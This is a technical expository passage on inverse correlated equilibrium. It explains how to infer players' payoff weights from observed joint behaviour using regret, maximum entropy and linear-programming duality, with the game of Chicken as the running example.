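# Inverse correlated equilibrium and maximum-entropy rationalization of joint behaviour

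## Games, equilibrium, regret and entropy

Inverse correlated equilibrium uses records of how a group of agents acted together to infer what they want and predict what they will do next. The records might show which route each driver took on successive mornings, or which hotel chains opened in which towns. The observer can see the choices but not the payoffs behind them, such as how much each driver minds a delay or a detour.

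Game theory usually starts with the payoffs and works out how rational players would act. The inverse problem, inferring payoffs from behaviour, is familiar for a single decision-maker, where machine learning researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning or inverse optimal control. It is harder with several decision-makers, because how good an action is depends on what the others do. A driver on a slow back road may dislike the motorway, or may just expect everyone else to be on it. The observer therefore needs a standard for when joint behaviour makes sense, which here is correlated equilibrium, a weaker condition than the better-known Nash equilibrium. Many predictions can meet this standard, so the observer also needs a rule for choosing among them. The rule used here comes from information theory.

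### Games and joint distributions

A normal-form game has a finite set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The players choose once, at the same time. *Inverse Correlated Equilibrium for Matrix Games* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2010) uses the game of Chicken as its test case. Two drivers reach a crossing, and each either goes straight or stops. Each cell of the table lists driver 1's payoff first.

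| | Driver 2 goes straight | Driver 2 stops |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 goes straight | −10, −10 | 1, 0 |
| Driver 1 stops | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

A joint distribution assigns a probability to every combination of actions, so in Chicken it consists of four numbers that sum to one. The players' actions need not be independent. If the drivers choose independently, the probability of a crash is the product of their probabilities of going straight. But two drivers who follow the same traffic light can each go straight half the time and never crash.

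The inverse problem involves three joint distributions. The true behaviour, σ, is the distribution that generates play. The demonstrated behaviour, σ̃, consists of the frequencies the observer recorded, which may differ noticeably from σ when there are few observations. The predicted behaviour, σ̂, is the distribution the method outputs.

### Nash and correlated equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, the players choose independently and none of them can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Chicken has three Nash equilibria, and in two of them one driver goes straight while the other stops. The driver who goes straight would get 0 instead of 1 by stopping, and the driver who stops would get −10 instead of 0 by going straight.

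In the remaining equilibrium both drivers randomise. Suppose driver 2 goes straight with probability q. Driver 1 then earns an average of −10q + (1 − q) = 1 − 11q by going straight and 0 by stopping. Driver 1 is willing to randomise only when these are equal, so q = 1/11, and by symmetry driver 1 also goes straight with probability 1/11. The general formula for Chicken in Forges and Ray (2024), *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, gives the same figure. The drivers do poorly in this equilibrium, with an average payoff of zero each. On average, both stop in 100 out of 121 meetings and they crash in one.

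A traffic light that shows green to driver 1 and red to driver 2 in 60% of meetings, and the reverse in the other 40%, does better. When driver 1 sees green, he can infer that driver 2 has red, so stopping would reduce his payoff from 1 to 0. When he sees red, he can infer that driver 2 is coming, so going would reduce his payoff from 0 to −10. The same reasoning applies to driver 2. Each driver does best to obey as long as the other obeys, and the average payoff is 0.6 for driver 1 and 0.4 for driver 2.

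This is a correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution from which no player gains by deviating after learning only their own recommended action. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because no pair of independent strategies produces it. If the drivers independently went straight 60% and 40% of the time, they would crash in 24% of meetings. Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that correlated equilibrium drops Nash equilibrium's requirement of independent play but still requires each action to be a best response given what the player can infer from that action.

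Formally, write a₋ᵢ for the actions of everyone except player i, and uᵢ for player i's payoff. A joint distribution σ is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i and every pair of actions x and y,

Σ σ(x, a₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(y, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x, a₋ᵢ)] ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over all a₋ᵢ. The bracket is what player i would gain by playing y in place of x, and σ weights each gain by how often the situation arises.

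The 60/40 light only alternates between the two pure Nash equilibria, but a correlated equilibrium can be more than a public lottery over Nash equilibria. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Aumann, 1974) gives an example with two players and three actions each. The best Nash equilibrium pays each player 14/3. A device that picks one of three outcomes with equal probability, and tells each player only their own action, pays each of them 5, and both still do best to comply. The gain depends on this privacy, since one player sometimes cannot tell which of two actions the other will take and complies because of that doubt.

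Players who adapt to one another over many encounters can arrive at correlated play without a device that sends them signals.

### Deviations and regret

A deviation is a rule f that changes one player's action, for instance "whenever told x, play y". Its regret is what the player would gain on average by following the rule while the others keep to their actions, and it is negative if the player would lose. Under the 60/40 light, driver 1's deviation "stop on green" has regret 0.6 × (0 − 1) = −0.6, and "go on red" has regret 0.4 × (−10 − 0) = −4. Driver 2's regrets are −0.4 and −6. All four are negative, so neither driver can gain by deviating, which is the equilibrium condition. Game theorists call joint behaviour an ε-equilibrium if no player can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating.

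How strict the condition is depends on which deviations are allowed. Blum and Mansour, in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, distinguish three families. External regret, which Hartline calls best-in-hindsight regret, is the largest gain from playing one fixed action regardless of the recommendation. Internal regret is the largest gain from replacing one action with another wherever it occurs, as when an investor wishes they had bought Microsoft shares every time they bought IBM. Swap regret is the largest gain when each action may be replaced with its own substitute.

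A player with ten actions has 10 fixed rules, 90 single replacements and ten billion complete replacement rules, but there is no need to check them all. Swap regret is the sum, over a player's actions, of the gain from the best substitute for each action. If "change nothing" counts as an option, this sum is at most the internal regret multiplied by the number of actions. So if no single replacement benefits the player, no combination of them does either. A joint distribution is therefore a correlated equilibrium if no player has positive internal regret, just as it is if no player has positive swap regret.

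External regret leads to a weaker concept. In a coarse correlated equilibrium no player gains by committing to one fixed action before seeing the recommendation. Forges and Ray illustrate the difference with a game that Moulin and Vial devised in 1978:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Middle | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

Suppose a device chooses Top–Left, Middle–Centre or Bottom–Right with probability 1/3 each. The row player earns (3 + 7 + 2)/3 = 4 on average by following it. Committing in advance to Top or Middle would earn 8/3, and committing to Bottom only 1, so following the device is better than any fixed action. The same is true for the column player. But a row player who hears "Bottom" can infer that the other will play Right, and can then earn 4 from Top instead of 2 from Bottom. Switching from Bottom to Top therefore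 has a regret of 1/3 × 2 = 2/3, so the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium. The game's only correlated equilibrium is Top–Left, where each player earns 3.

Every Nash equilibrium is therefore a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so the larger sets are never empty. Forges and Ray note that correlated and coarse correlated equilibria are the same whenever every player has only two actions, as in Chicken. At the crossing, for example, a driver who decides always to go straight changes what she does only on red, so her deviation is the same as following the rule "go on red". The two kinds of equilibrium also coincide when players choose independently, because a recommendation then gives a player no information about what the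 others will do, and seeing it first is no advantage.

### Payoffs as weighted features

So far the payoffs were given. An observer who has to infer them, and who allows any payoff at any outcome, has little to go on. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2018), in *Computational Rationalization*, assume instead that every outcome has measurable features for each player, and that the payoff is a weighted sum of these. For a driver choosing a route, the features could be travel time, distance, average speed and the number of intersections. What the observer lacks is the vector of utility weights, w, that turns them into a payoff:

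uᵢ(a | w) = ⟨uᵢ(a), w⟩.

On the right, uᵢ(a) is now the list of features of outcome a for player i, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, the sum of each feature times its weight. In the basic set-up, all players share the same weights w. Players can have different tastes if separate features are added for each player.

Chicken has this form with two features. The first equals 1 when the driver crashes, and the second equals 1 when the driver gets across alone. Weights of −10 and 1 reproduce the payoff table. A deviation's regret features are the vector of average feature changes it causes. For driver 1 under the 60/40 light, "go on red" adds a crash in 40% of meetings, which gives (0.4, 0), and "stop on green" removes a crossing in 60% of them, which gives (0, −0.6). Their inner products with w = (−10, 1) are the regrets of −4 and −0.6 computed above.

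An observer who records the 60/40 pattern but does not know w can try to infer w by assuming only that the pattern is a correlated equilibrium. Neither driver can then gain by going on red or stopping on green. This requires only that the weight on crashing not be positive and the weight on crossing not be negative. Weights of −10 and 1 qualify, but so do −0.001 and 1,000, which would describe drivers who barely mind crashing. The record cannot show how much the drivers would mind a crash because they never crash in it.

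The pair (0, 0) also qualifies. If every payoff is zero, every deviation has zero regret, so any behaviour is an equilibrium, including a crash at every meeting. Ng and Russell identified this degeneracy for single agents in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). A large set of reward functions makes the observed behaviour optimal, and that set always includes the function that is zero everywhere. Excluding (0, 0) does not help much, because weights very close to zero remain, as do odd ones like the pair above.

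There can also be too few explanations. Without the light, the drivers might choose independently at the same rates, 60% and 40%. Driver 1 then faces someone who goes straight 40% of the time, so randomising is optimal only if a crash is exactly 1.5 times as bad as a crossing is good. Driver 2 faces someone who goes straight 60% of the time, which requires a ratio of 2/3. If the drivers share the same weights, both conditions hold only when those weights are zero. Waugh and colleagues note more generally that, once the trivial payoffs are excluded, the recorded behaviour may not be optimal under any that remain, because agents are imperfect and models of their situation are only approximate. An observer who insists on exact equilibrium can end up with far too many explanations or with none worth having. This is the main reason to work instead with the regret in the observed play, which is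 a matter of degree.

### Entropy and log-loss

Knowing the payoffs would still not settle the prediction. In Chicken, a light that favours driver 1 in 60% of meetings is a correlated equilibrium, and so is one that favours driver 1 in 99%, or in any other share. The principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957, is a rule for such cases: among the distributions that satisfy the known constraints, choose the one with the highest Shannon entropy. The entropy of a joint distribution is

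H(σ) = −Σ σ(a) log σ(a),

summed over all outcomes a, where outcomes of probability zero contribute nothing. It measures how uncertain the outcome is. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and a different base only rescales the figure. The 60/40 light has entropy −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97 bits. A certain outcome has entropy 0, and four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, the most that Chicken permits. The mixed Nash equilibrium comes to about 0.88 bits, less than the light, even though it puts some probability on all four outcomes; both cars stop so often that there is little left to be uncertain about.

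Log-loss is the usual measure of how good a probabilistic prediction is. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the prediction gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better. Suppose play follows the 60/40 light and a forecaster predicts an even split between the two drivers. Whichever driver goes, the forecast probability was 1/2, so the log-loss is −log₂ ½ = 1 bit. A forecaster who knew the true proportions would average 0.97 bits, which is the entropy of the light and the lowest possible average. Predicting the mixed Nash equilibrium gives each of the two outcomes that occur a probability of only 10/121, for a log-loss of about 3.6 bits, which is worse than the 2 bits from treating all four outcomes as equally likely. Predicting that driver 1 always goes is worst, because the log-loss becomes infinite the first time driver 2 gets a green light.

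### Origins

Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974, in an article mostly about what happens when players base their choices on events whose probabilities they may disagree about. Forges and Ray trace the name "correlated equilibrium" to a paper by Rosenthal from the same year. In 1987 Aumann gave the concept a second foundation, based on players who share a prior and whose rationality is common knowledge. In 2007 Ortiz, Schapire and Kakade introduced maximum entropy, in *Maximum Entropy Correlated Equilibria*, as a way to select one correlated equilibrium from the many that a game with known payoffs may have.

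In 2010, Waugh and colleagues posed the inverse problem as the multi-agent extension of inverse optimal control. They kept the entropy principle but no longer assumed that the payoffs were known. They developed the approach further in 2011. *Computational Rationalization*, the longer treatment, covers games that vary from one observation to the next and uses data on the hotel market in Texas.

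## Which parts of payoff inference are linear, and where Nash equilibrium breaks this

Whether an observer can infer payoffs from behaviour depends largely on whether the problem is convex. A set is convex if the average of any two members is also a member. Minimising a convex function over a convex set is usually practical even with many unknowns, because any point that is lowest in its own neighbourhood is also lowest in the whole set. The simplest case is a linear programme, which optimises a linear quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities. Correlated equilibrium leads to convex problems more often than Nash equilibrium does, though the difference arises more in handling data and making predictions than in finding payoffs.

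### One inequality, three problems

The correlated equilibrium condition, for every player i and every pair of actions x and y, is

Σ σ(x, a₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(y, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x, a₋ᵢ)] ≤ 0.

Every term in the correlated equilibrium condition multiplies one probability by one payoff difference, so no term contains a product of two probabilities or two payoffs. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016) write the condition in *Inverse Game Theory* as pᵀCu ≥ 0, where p lists the probabilities and u lists a player's payoffs. C is a fixed matrix of zeros, ones and minus ones that pairs each outcome with the outcome the deviation would produce.

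In Chicken, let c be the weight on a crash and g the weight on getting across alone. Let GG, GS, SG and SS be the probabilities of the four outcomes, where G means go, S means stop, and driver 1's action comes first. The equilibrium conditions are as follows.

| | Driver 1 | Driver 2 |
|---|---|---|
| On green, going is at least as good as stopping | c·GG + g·GS ≥ 0 | c·GG + g·SG ≥ 0 |
| On red, stopping is at least as good as going | c·SG + g·SS ≤ 0 | c·GS + g·SS ≤ 0 |

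If the observer knows the payoffs, c = −10 and g = 1, and wants to know what behaviour they permit, the conditions are linear in the four probabilities. GS and SG must each be at least ten times GG, and SS can be at most ten times either of them. The distributions that satisfy these conditions form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Brandenburg, Hollering and Portakal (2022), in *Combinatorics of Correlated Equilibria*, work out the polytope for a version of Chicken in which the payoff for a crash is −99, and find five corners, three of which are Nash equilibria. The same is true when the payoff is −10. At one of the other two corners, there are no crashes and both drivers stop in 10 meetings out of 12. At the other, they never both stop, and they crash in one meeting out of 21. Every other correlated equilibrium is a weighted average of these five.

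Now suppose the observer knows the behaviour and wants to infer the payoffs. Say the drivers crash in 2% of meetings, each crosses alone in 40%, and both stop in 18%. The conditions are now linear in c and g. The green-light conditions imply that a crash is at most 20 times as bad as a crossing is good, and the red-light conditions imply that it is at least 0.45 times as bad. The weights between these limits form a convex cone, because averages and positive multiples of solutions are also solutions.

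Because of those multiples, no amount of data on behaviour can reveal the scale of the payoffs, and the all-zero solution always fits. Kuleshov and Schrijvers exclude that solution by requiring each player's parameters to sum to one, which keeps the problem linear. In Chicken, however, this requirement would also exclude the true weights, which sum to −9, and every positive multiple of them. Fixing g at 1 works better here, but only because the observer already knows that drivers like to get across.

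If both the behaviour and the payoffs are unknown, the condition is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each set of unknowns only while the other stays fixed. The solutions then need not form a convex set. For example, bumper-car drivers for whom a crash is half as bad as a crossing is good (c = −0.5, g = 1) are in equilibrium if they crash in half of their meetings and each crosses alone in a quarter. Road drivers with c = −10 and g = 1 are in equilibrium under a traffic light that is green for each of them half the time. The average of these two solutions has c = −5.25 and g = 1, with crashes in 25% of meetings and each driver crossing alone in 37.5%. It is not a solution, because a driver would gain 0.25 × 5.25 − 0.375 ≈ 0.94 by stopping on green.

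The bilinear problem arises when an observer looks simultaneously for payoffs and for a prediction that is an equilibrium under them. Waugh and colleagues avoid it by using duality to remove the unknown weights from the constraints on the prediction.

### Payoffs behind a known Nash equilibrium

Payoff inference is convex under Nash equilibrium, as it is under correlated equilibrium, if the observer knows each player's exact strategy. Multiplying the strategies together gives a joint distribution, and because every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, the payoffs satisfy the same linear inequalities as before. Kuleshov and Schrijvers summarise this by saying that a Nash equilibrium is hard to compute but easy to rationalise.

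In the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, each driver goes straight with probability 1/11. The green-light condition reduces to c + 10g ≥ 0 and the red-light condition to c + 10g ≤ 0, so c must equal −10g. The observer can therefore recover the exact ratio between the two weights, which was impossible with the 60/40 traffic light. But this equation does not determine their signs, because drivers who enjoyed crashing and disliked crossing alone, with weights of 10 and −1, would also be willing to randomise at 1/11.

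*Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2024) turns this observation into an algorithm. One procedure chooses payoff parameters to minimize the players' total gain from deviating, while an opposing procedure chooses deviations to maximize it. If each player's regret is convex in the parameters, as it is when payoffs are weighted sums of features, the parameters that explain the behaviour form a convex set, even in games whose set of Nash equilibria is not convex. In games that also meet some standard smoothness conditions, the algorithm comes within ε of a solution in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². Goktas and colleagues remark that this should ease worries that inverse game theory inherits the difficulty of computing equilibria. They also extend the method to games played over many steps, even though the gain from a deviation in those games is no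 longer linear in the deviating player's strategy.

This assumes that the observer knows the equilibrium strategies, or can sample from them freely, and that they are an equilibrium for some parameters under consideration. Nash equilibrium is harder to work with when the observer has only a limited record of play or wants to predict future behaviour.

### What independence costs

When players choose independently, each joint probability is the product of the players' individual probabilities. If driver 1 goes straight with probability s and driver 2 with probability t, the probability of a crash is st, and driver 1's green-light condition becomes s(1 − 11t) ≥ 0, which is quadratic. Each additional player adds another factor, so the conditions for n players are polynomials of degree up to n. *Finding All Nash Equilibria of a Finite Game Using Polynomial Algebra* describes a game's Nash equilibria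 as the real solutions of a system of polynomial equations and inequalities.

In Chicken, the drivers' choices are independent exactly when GG × SS = GS × SG. This equation describes a curved surface that meets the polytope of correlated equilibria at only three points, the three Nash equilibria, so the set of Nash equilibria is not convex. Averaging the two pure equilibria as joint distributions gives an even traffic light, under which the drivers' choices are not independent. If each driver instead averages their own two strategies, each goes straight half the time, independently of the other. This is not an equilibrium, because going straight then earns −4.5 on average and stopping earns 0.

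In larger games, Nash equilibria can form much more complicated sets. Datta (2003), in *Universality of Nash Equilibria*, shows that the equilibria in which every player gives every action positive probability can form essentially any real algebraic variety, meaning the solution set of a system of polynomial equations, such as a circle. *A vector bundle approach to Nash equilibria* (2025) notes that her result needs only three players, or only two actions per player if more players are allowed. The set of correlated equilibria can also be complicated, but it is always convex. Brandenburg and colleagues cite a proof that the payoffs from correlated equilibria can form any convex polytope.

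Recorded frequencies can also fail to be independent even when two drivers choose independently. To be independent, the number of crashes times the number of double stops must equal the product of the other two counts. Four counts of 25 pass this test, but 26, 24, 25 and 25 fail it. After 101 meetings, no record can pass unless one driver did the same thing every time, because 101 is prime. An observer who assumes Nash equilibrium must therefore replace the recorded frequencies, usually by calculating how often each driver went straight and multiplying the two rates.

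If play is independent and the record is long, this gives nearly the right distribution. Small errors in the recorded rates can still rule out every sensible payoff. Two drivers who share the same weights but randomise at different rates are both indifferent only if those weights are zero, as with the 60% and 40% rates earlier, so recorded rates of 10% and 8% leave only zero weights. The observer has to allow some regret, which keeps the problem linear and leaves a set of possible payoffs.

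This fragility has a geometric explanation. According to *On the dimensions of correlated equilibrium polytopes of generic games* (2026), if the payoffs are not exceptional and every action has positive probability in at least one correlated equilibrium, the game's correlated equilibria either fill a region of full dimension or consist of a single point. If there is only one, it is also the game's only Nash equilibrium. If they fill a region, the Nash equilibria all lie on its surface, by a 2004 result that Brandenburg and colleagues cite. A small error in the frequencies can then push a Nash equilibrium outside the region, whereas a correlated equilibrium in the interior stays inside if the error is small enough.

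### Choosing an equilibrium for every candidate payoff

Statisticians often estimate unknown quantities by maximum likelihood, choosing the values under which the data would have been most probable. This is the same as minimising log-loss on the data. To estimate payoffs this way, the observer must solve the game for each candidate payoff to find the behaviour it would produce. Bajari, Hong and Ryan (2010), in *Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game of Complete Information*, propose simulation-based estimators that use algorithms for finding all of a game's Nash equilibria.

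When a game has several equilibria, knowing them all is not enough to compute a likelihood, because the likelihood also depends on how often the players use each one. Econometricians call a model incomplete if it has no rule for how equilibria are selected. *Estimating Discrete Games of Complete Information* (2022) notes that maximum likelihood does not apply to incomplete models, and that completing them with an ad hoc rule may misdescribe how players choose.

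Chicken shows how much the rule matters. Suppose one driver or the other gets across alone at every recorded meeting, and let a crash be k times as bad as a crossing is good. If the observer assumes that the drivers always play the mixed equilibrium, each driver goes straight with probability 1/(1 + k). The probability that a particular driver gets across alone is then k/(1 + k)², which is highest when k = 1. The observer would therefore infer that a crash is exactly as bad as a crossing is good, and would predict a crash in a quarter of meetings, although none was recorded. If the observer instead lets the drivers switch freely between the two pure equilibria, every positive k fits perfectly, so the data don't narrow down how bad a crash is.

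Estimation can still be possible when a game has several equilibria. *Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria* (de Paula, 2012) points out that multiplicity can even help identify a model in some cases, and that ignoring it is dangerous. Using correlated equilibrium still requires a choice, since a game often has infinitely many correlated equilibria. Unlike Nash equilibria in general, however, they form a convex set, so a rule such as "take the one with the highest entropy" selects exactly one, which can be found by solving a convex problem.

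### Pooled records

Observers often combine data from different times and places without knowing which equilibrium the players were using each time. They can safely do this with correlated equilibrium if the payoffs are the same throughout, because a mixture of correlated equilibria is itself a correlated equilibrium. The regret of a deviation under a mixture is the weighted average of its regrets under the components, so if none of those is positive, the average isn't either.

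Suppose driver 1 always goes straight at one crossing, driver 2 always goes straight at another, and 60% of the recorded meetings come from the first crossing. Each crossing is in a pure Nash equilibrium. The pooled record looks just like the one from the 60/40 traffic light, and the true weights of −10 and 1 are among those that explain it.

An observer who treats the same record as independent play would expect the drivers to crash in 24% of meetings, although they never did. The implied behaviour is also far from equilibrium under the true payoffs, since Driver 1 would average 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × 1 = −3.4 by going straight and 0 by stopping. The drivers played a Nash equilibrium at each crossing, and the error comes entirely from assuming that the pooled data also form one.

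*Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* (Tamer, Ziani and Syrgkanis, 2017) uses this property to estimate how much bidders value what they bid for. Auction records rarely show what bidders knew about one another. The paper assumes that each bidder bid optimally given their information and the others' strategies, but it allows both the information and the equilibrium to vary between auctions in ways the observer doesn't know. Every such outcome is a Bayes correlated equilibrium, a version of correlated equilibrium for players with private information, and any mixture of these equilibria is also one. The valuations consistent with the data are therefore the same whether a single equilibrium or an unknown mixture produced the bids. To test a proposed distribution of valuations, the observer checks whether a linear programme has a solution.

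Pooling does lose information. Suppose half the data come from drivers in the mixed Nash equilibrium and half from drivers with an even traffic light. An observer who can separate the two halves learns from the first that a crash is exactly ten times as bad as a crossing is good. In the pooled data, the drivers crash in 2 meetings out of 484, each gets across alone in 141, and both stop in 200. From these figures, the observer can infer only that the ratio is between about 1.4 and 70.5, a wide range that still includes the true value.

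Pooling people with different payoffs is worse. If the observer mixes bumper-car drivers and road drivers equally, 25% of the pooled meetings end in a crash, and each driver gets across alone in 37.5%. A single set of weights can explain this record only if a crash is at most 1.5 times as bad as a crossing is good. The bumper-car drivers meet this condition because a crash is only half as bad for them, but for the road drivers it is ten times as bad. The observer cannot detect this problem from the record alone.

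### The zero-sum exception

Nash equilibrium is much easier to work with in two-player zero-sum games, where whatever one player wins the other loses. Each player can find a strategy with the best guaranteed average payoff by solving a linear programme. The average of two optimal strategies is also optimal, and any optimal strategy for one player forms a Nash equilibrium with any optimal strategy for the other. The Nash equilibria, as pairs of strategies, therefore form a convex set.

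In a two-player zero-sum game, it is also safe to treat pooled equilibrium data as independent play. Suppose player 1 averages V in a correlated equilibrium. No fixed action would earn player 1 more than V against player 2's overall frequencies, because otherwise player 1 would deviate. For the same reason, no fixed action by player 2 would hold player 1 below V. Two independent players with these overall frequencies would therefore be in a Nash equilibrium. The argument fails in Chicken, where a crash hurts both drivers, because it requires one player's loss to be the other's gain. Even in a zero-sum game, though, solving for payoffs and strategies together is not a linear problem, because the payoffs are still multiplied by the strategy probabilities.

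Another way to make the inverse problem usable again is to add entropy to Nash play, which gives a quantal response equilibrium. Players still choose independently and favour actions with higher expected payoffs, but they don't always take the best one. For two-player zero-sum games, *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that under this equilibrium the logarithms of the ratios between action probabilities give linear equations in the payoff weights.

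### Explaining and computing equilibria in large games

A linear problem can still be too large to write down. If thirty drivers each choose between two routes, there are more than a billion possible outcomes, and each additional driver doubles the number. Real games of this size usually have structure that lets us describe them much more briefly. In a graphical game, a player's payoff depends only on a few neighbours in a network. In a congestion game, such as driving on shared roads, it depends only on how many players use each resource.

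Kuleshov and Schrijvers show how to find payoffs in such games without listing the outcomes. They write each payoff as a sum of a small number of unknown values, such as the delay on a given road when a given number of cars use it. The equilibrium condition for replacing one action with another then has one coefficient for each unknown value. On a road network, the coefficients depend on the probability that exactly a given number of other drivers use a road, which can be calculated quickly by adding the drivers one at a time. The linear programme grows polynomially with the number of players and actions. The method works for graphical games, congestion games and several related classes, including polymatrix games, in which each player plays a separate two-player game against every other and adds up the payoffs. It can also combine observations from different games, such as days on which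 different roads are closed.

The behaviour must also have a compact description, as a mixture of a manageable number of distributions in which players act independently. A record of observations always has one, because each observed outcome can be treated as independent play with no randomising. But the method also requires the behaviour to be an exact equilibrium, and a finite record is rarely one under sensible payoffs.

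The problem becomes much harder if the observer does not know the structure of the game. Kuleshov and Schrijvers consider graphical games in which the observer has a list of candidate networks for each game and must find the right ones along with the payoffs. They prove that this is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. Their proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, with clauses such as "A or B or not C". Each variable is a player with the actions "true" and "false", and each clause is a separate game in which one of that clause's three players has a link to an extra player. A linked player has to prefer the action that the clause calls for, and has the same preferences in every game. An observer who finds consistent payoffs and links has therefore found values that satisfy every clause. The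 difficulty comes from the number of possible combinations of links, since the payoffs are easy to find once the links are known.

The forward problem is to compute an equilibrium from known payoffs, and its difficulty depends on which equilibrium is wanted. The table collects results that Jiang and Leyton-Brown prove or review in two 2011 papers, *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games* and *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games*. The "best" equilibrium is the one with the highest total payoff.

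| | Any Nash equilibrium | Any correlated equilibrium | The best correlated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full payoff table | PPAD-hard | Linear programme | Linear programme |
| Compact description | PPAD-hard for some classes | Polynomial for most classes | NP-hard for graphical, polymatrix and congestion games |

Computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even with two players, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but no known efficient general method for finding it. Computing the equilibrium requires finding which actions each player uses and how often, and each player's answer depends on everyone else's. Explaining an observed equilibrium is easier because the observer already has those frequencies and only needs to find payoffs under which no player gains by deviating.

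Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's Ellipsoid Against Hope method finds a correlated equilibrium from a compact description of a game more indirectly. It searches for a solution to the dual problem, which has few unknowns but a huge number of constraints and is known to have no solution. The search finds a modest number of constraints that cannot all be satisfied together, from which a correlated equilibrium can be constructed. Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar found in 2010 that rounding problems could keep the method from producing an exact equilibrium. Jiang and Leyton-Brown fixed this by making each constraint correspond to a single outcome of the game. Their version returns an exact equilibrium that gives positive probability to only a manageable number of outcomes, but it requires an efficient way to calculate a player's average payoff when everyone randomises independently.

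In *The Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibria*, Hart and Nisan (2013) study algorithms that can only look up payoffs one outcome at a time. With n players and two actions each, a randomised algorithm can find an approximate correlated equilibrium by simulating players who adjust to their past regret, using a number of look-ups that grows like n log n. An algorithm that does not randomise needs exponentially many look-ups in the worst case. Even with randomisation, finding an exact correlated equilibrium requires either exponentially many look-ups or an exponentially large answer. Hart and Nisan also report later proofs that even an approximate Nash equilibrium requires exponentially many look-ups.

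None of these efficient methods lets the user choose which correlated equilibrium it finds. Jiang and Leyton-Brown remark that an arbitrary one is of limited value when a game can have infinitely many. Finding the best one remains tractable in some classes, including symmetric games, graphical games whose networks are close to being trees, and polymatrix games on trees. An observer who wants to predict behaviour also needs a particular equilibrium.

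## The inverse correlated equilibrium polytope

An observer who does not know the payoffs cannot tell whether a prediction is an equilibrium. Waugh and colleagues therefore require that, for every possible set of payoffs, the prediction give the players no more incentive to deviate than their actual behaviour did. They then show that a finite list of linear constraints expresses this requirement.

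### No more regret under any payoffs

Let Φ be the set of deviations under consideration, and let r_f(σ) be the vector of regret features of deviation f under the joint distribution σ. The overall regret of σ under weights w is the regret of the most profitable deviation open to any player:

Regret(σ | w) = max over f in Φ of ⟨r_f(σ), w⟩.

Waugh and colleagues assume that, of two joint distributions, players prefer the one with less regret under their true weights, w\*. The players' regret may still be large, because the assumption only requires them to tell which of the two has less.

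A prediction σ̂ is strongly rational if, for every weight vector w,

Regret(σ̂ | w) ≤ Regret(σ | w).

Strong rationality is sufficient because a condition that holds for every w also holds for w\*, so the players do not prefer their true behaviour to the prediction. It is necessary because an observer who knows nothing about the weights cannot rule out any w. If the condition fails for some w and that w is the true one, the players would prefer their true behaviour to the prediction.

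The assumption about preferences is less natural than it looks, because no driver chooses a joint distribution, and a driver who could choose one would compare payoffs rather than regrets. If "do nothing" counts as a deviation, every correlated equilibrium has zero regret under the true payoffs. Drivers in Chicken who compared regrets would then be indifferent between the 60/40 traffic light, which gives them payoffs of 0.6 and 0.4, and the mixed Nash equilibrium, which gives them both zero. Strong rationality is easier to defend as a stability condition, which requires that deviating from the prediction be no more profitable than deviating from the behaviour it imitates.

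In practice the observer has only the demonstrated behaviour σ̃ and uses it in place of σ. The examples below treat the two as equal.

### Removing the weights

With both w and σ̂ unknown, strong rationality is a bilinear problem, not a convex one. The observer could instead write a separate constraint for each w. Each constraint is convex in σ̂, so the strongly rational predictions form a convex set, but there are infinitely many constraints, and the set is difficult to describe finitely. Even testing one prediction is difficult, because the observer would have to find the w that maximises Regret(σ̂ | w) − Regret(σ | w). This is a difference between two maxima, so a search can get stuck at a local maximum.

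In 2011 Waugh and colleagues solved this with linear-programming duality. Every linear programme has a dual, another linear programme with one unknown for each constraint of the original. If either has a finite optimum, so does the other, and their optimal values are equal.

1. The largest predicted regret stays within a bound exactly when every predicted regret does, so it is enough to consider one deviation f at a time. Write b for its regret features under the prediction, r_f(σ̂), and a_g for the regret features of each deviation g under the true behaviour, r_g(σ). The requirement is that ⟨b, w⟩ never exceeds the largest of the ⟨a_g, w⟩, whatever w is.

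2. To look for a violation, maximise ⟨b, w⟩ − t over w and t, subject to t ≥ ⟨a_g, w⟩ for every g. The best t equals the largest true regret, so the objective is the amount by which the predicted regret exceeds it. Setting w and t to zero gives an excess of zero. If some w gives a positive excess, doubling w doubles the excess, and there is no maximum. The optimum is therefore zero if the requirement holds and infinite if it does not.

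3. Give each constraint a multiplier η_g ≥ 0 and add the constraints to the objective. The result, ⟨b − Σ η_g a_g, w⟩ + (Σ η_g − 1)t, is at least as large as the original objective wherever the constraints hold. Since w and t can have any size and sign, it stays finite only if b = Σ η_g a_g and Σ η_g = 1, and it then equals zero.

4. By duality, the optimum in step 2 is zero exactly when multipliers with these properties exist. The requirement for all w has become a requirement that some η exists, and w no longer appears.

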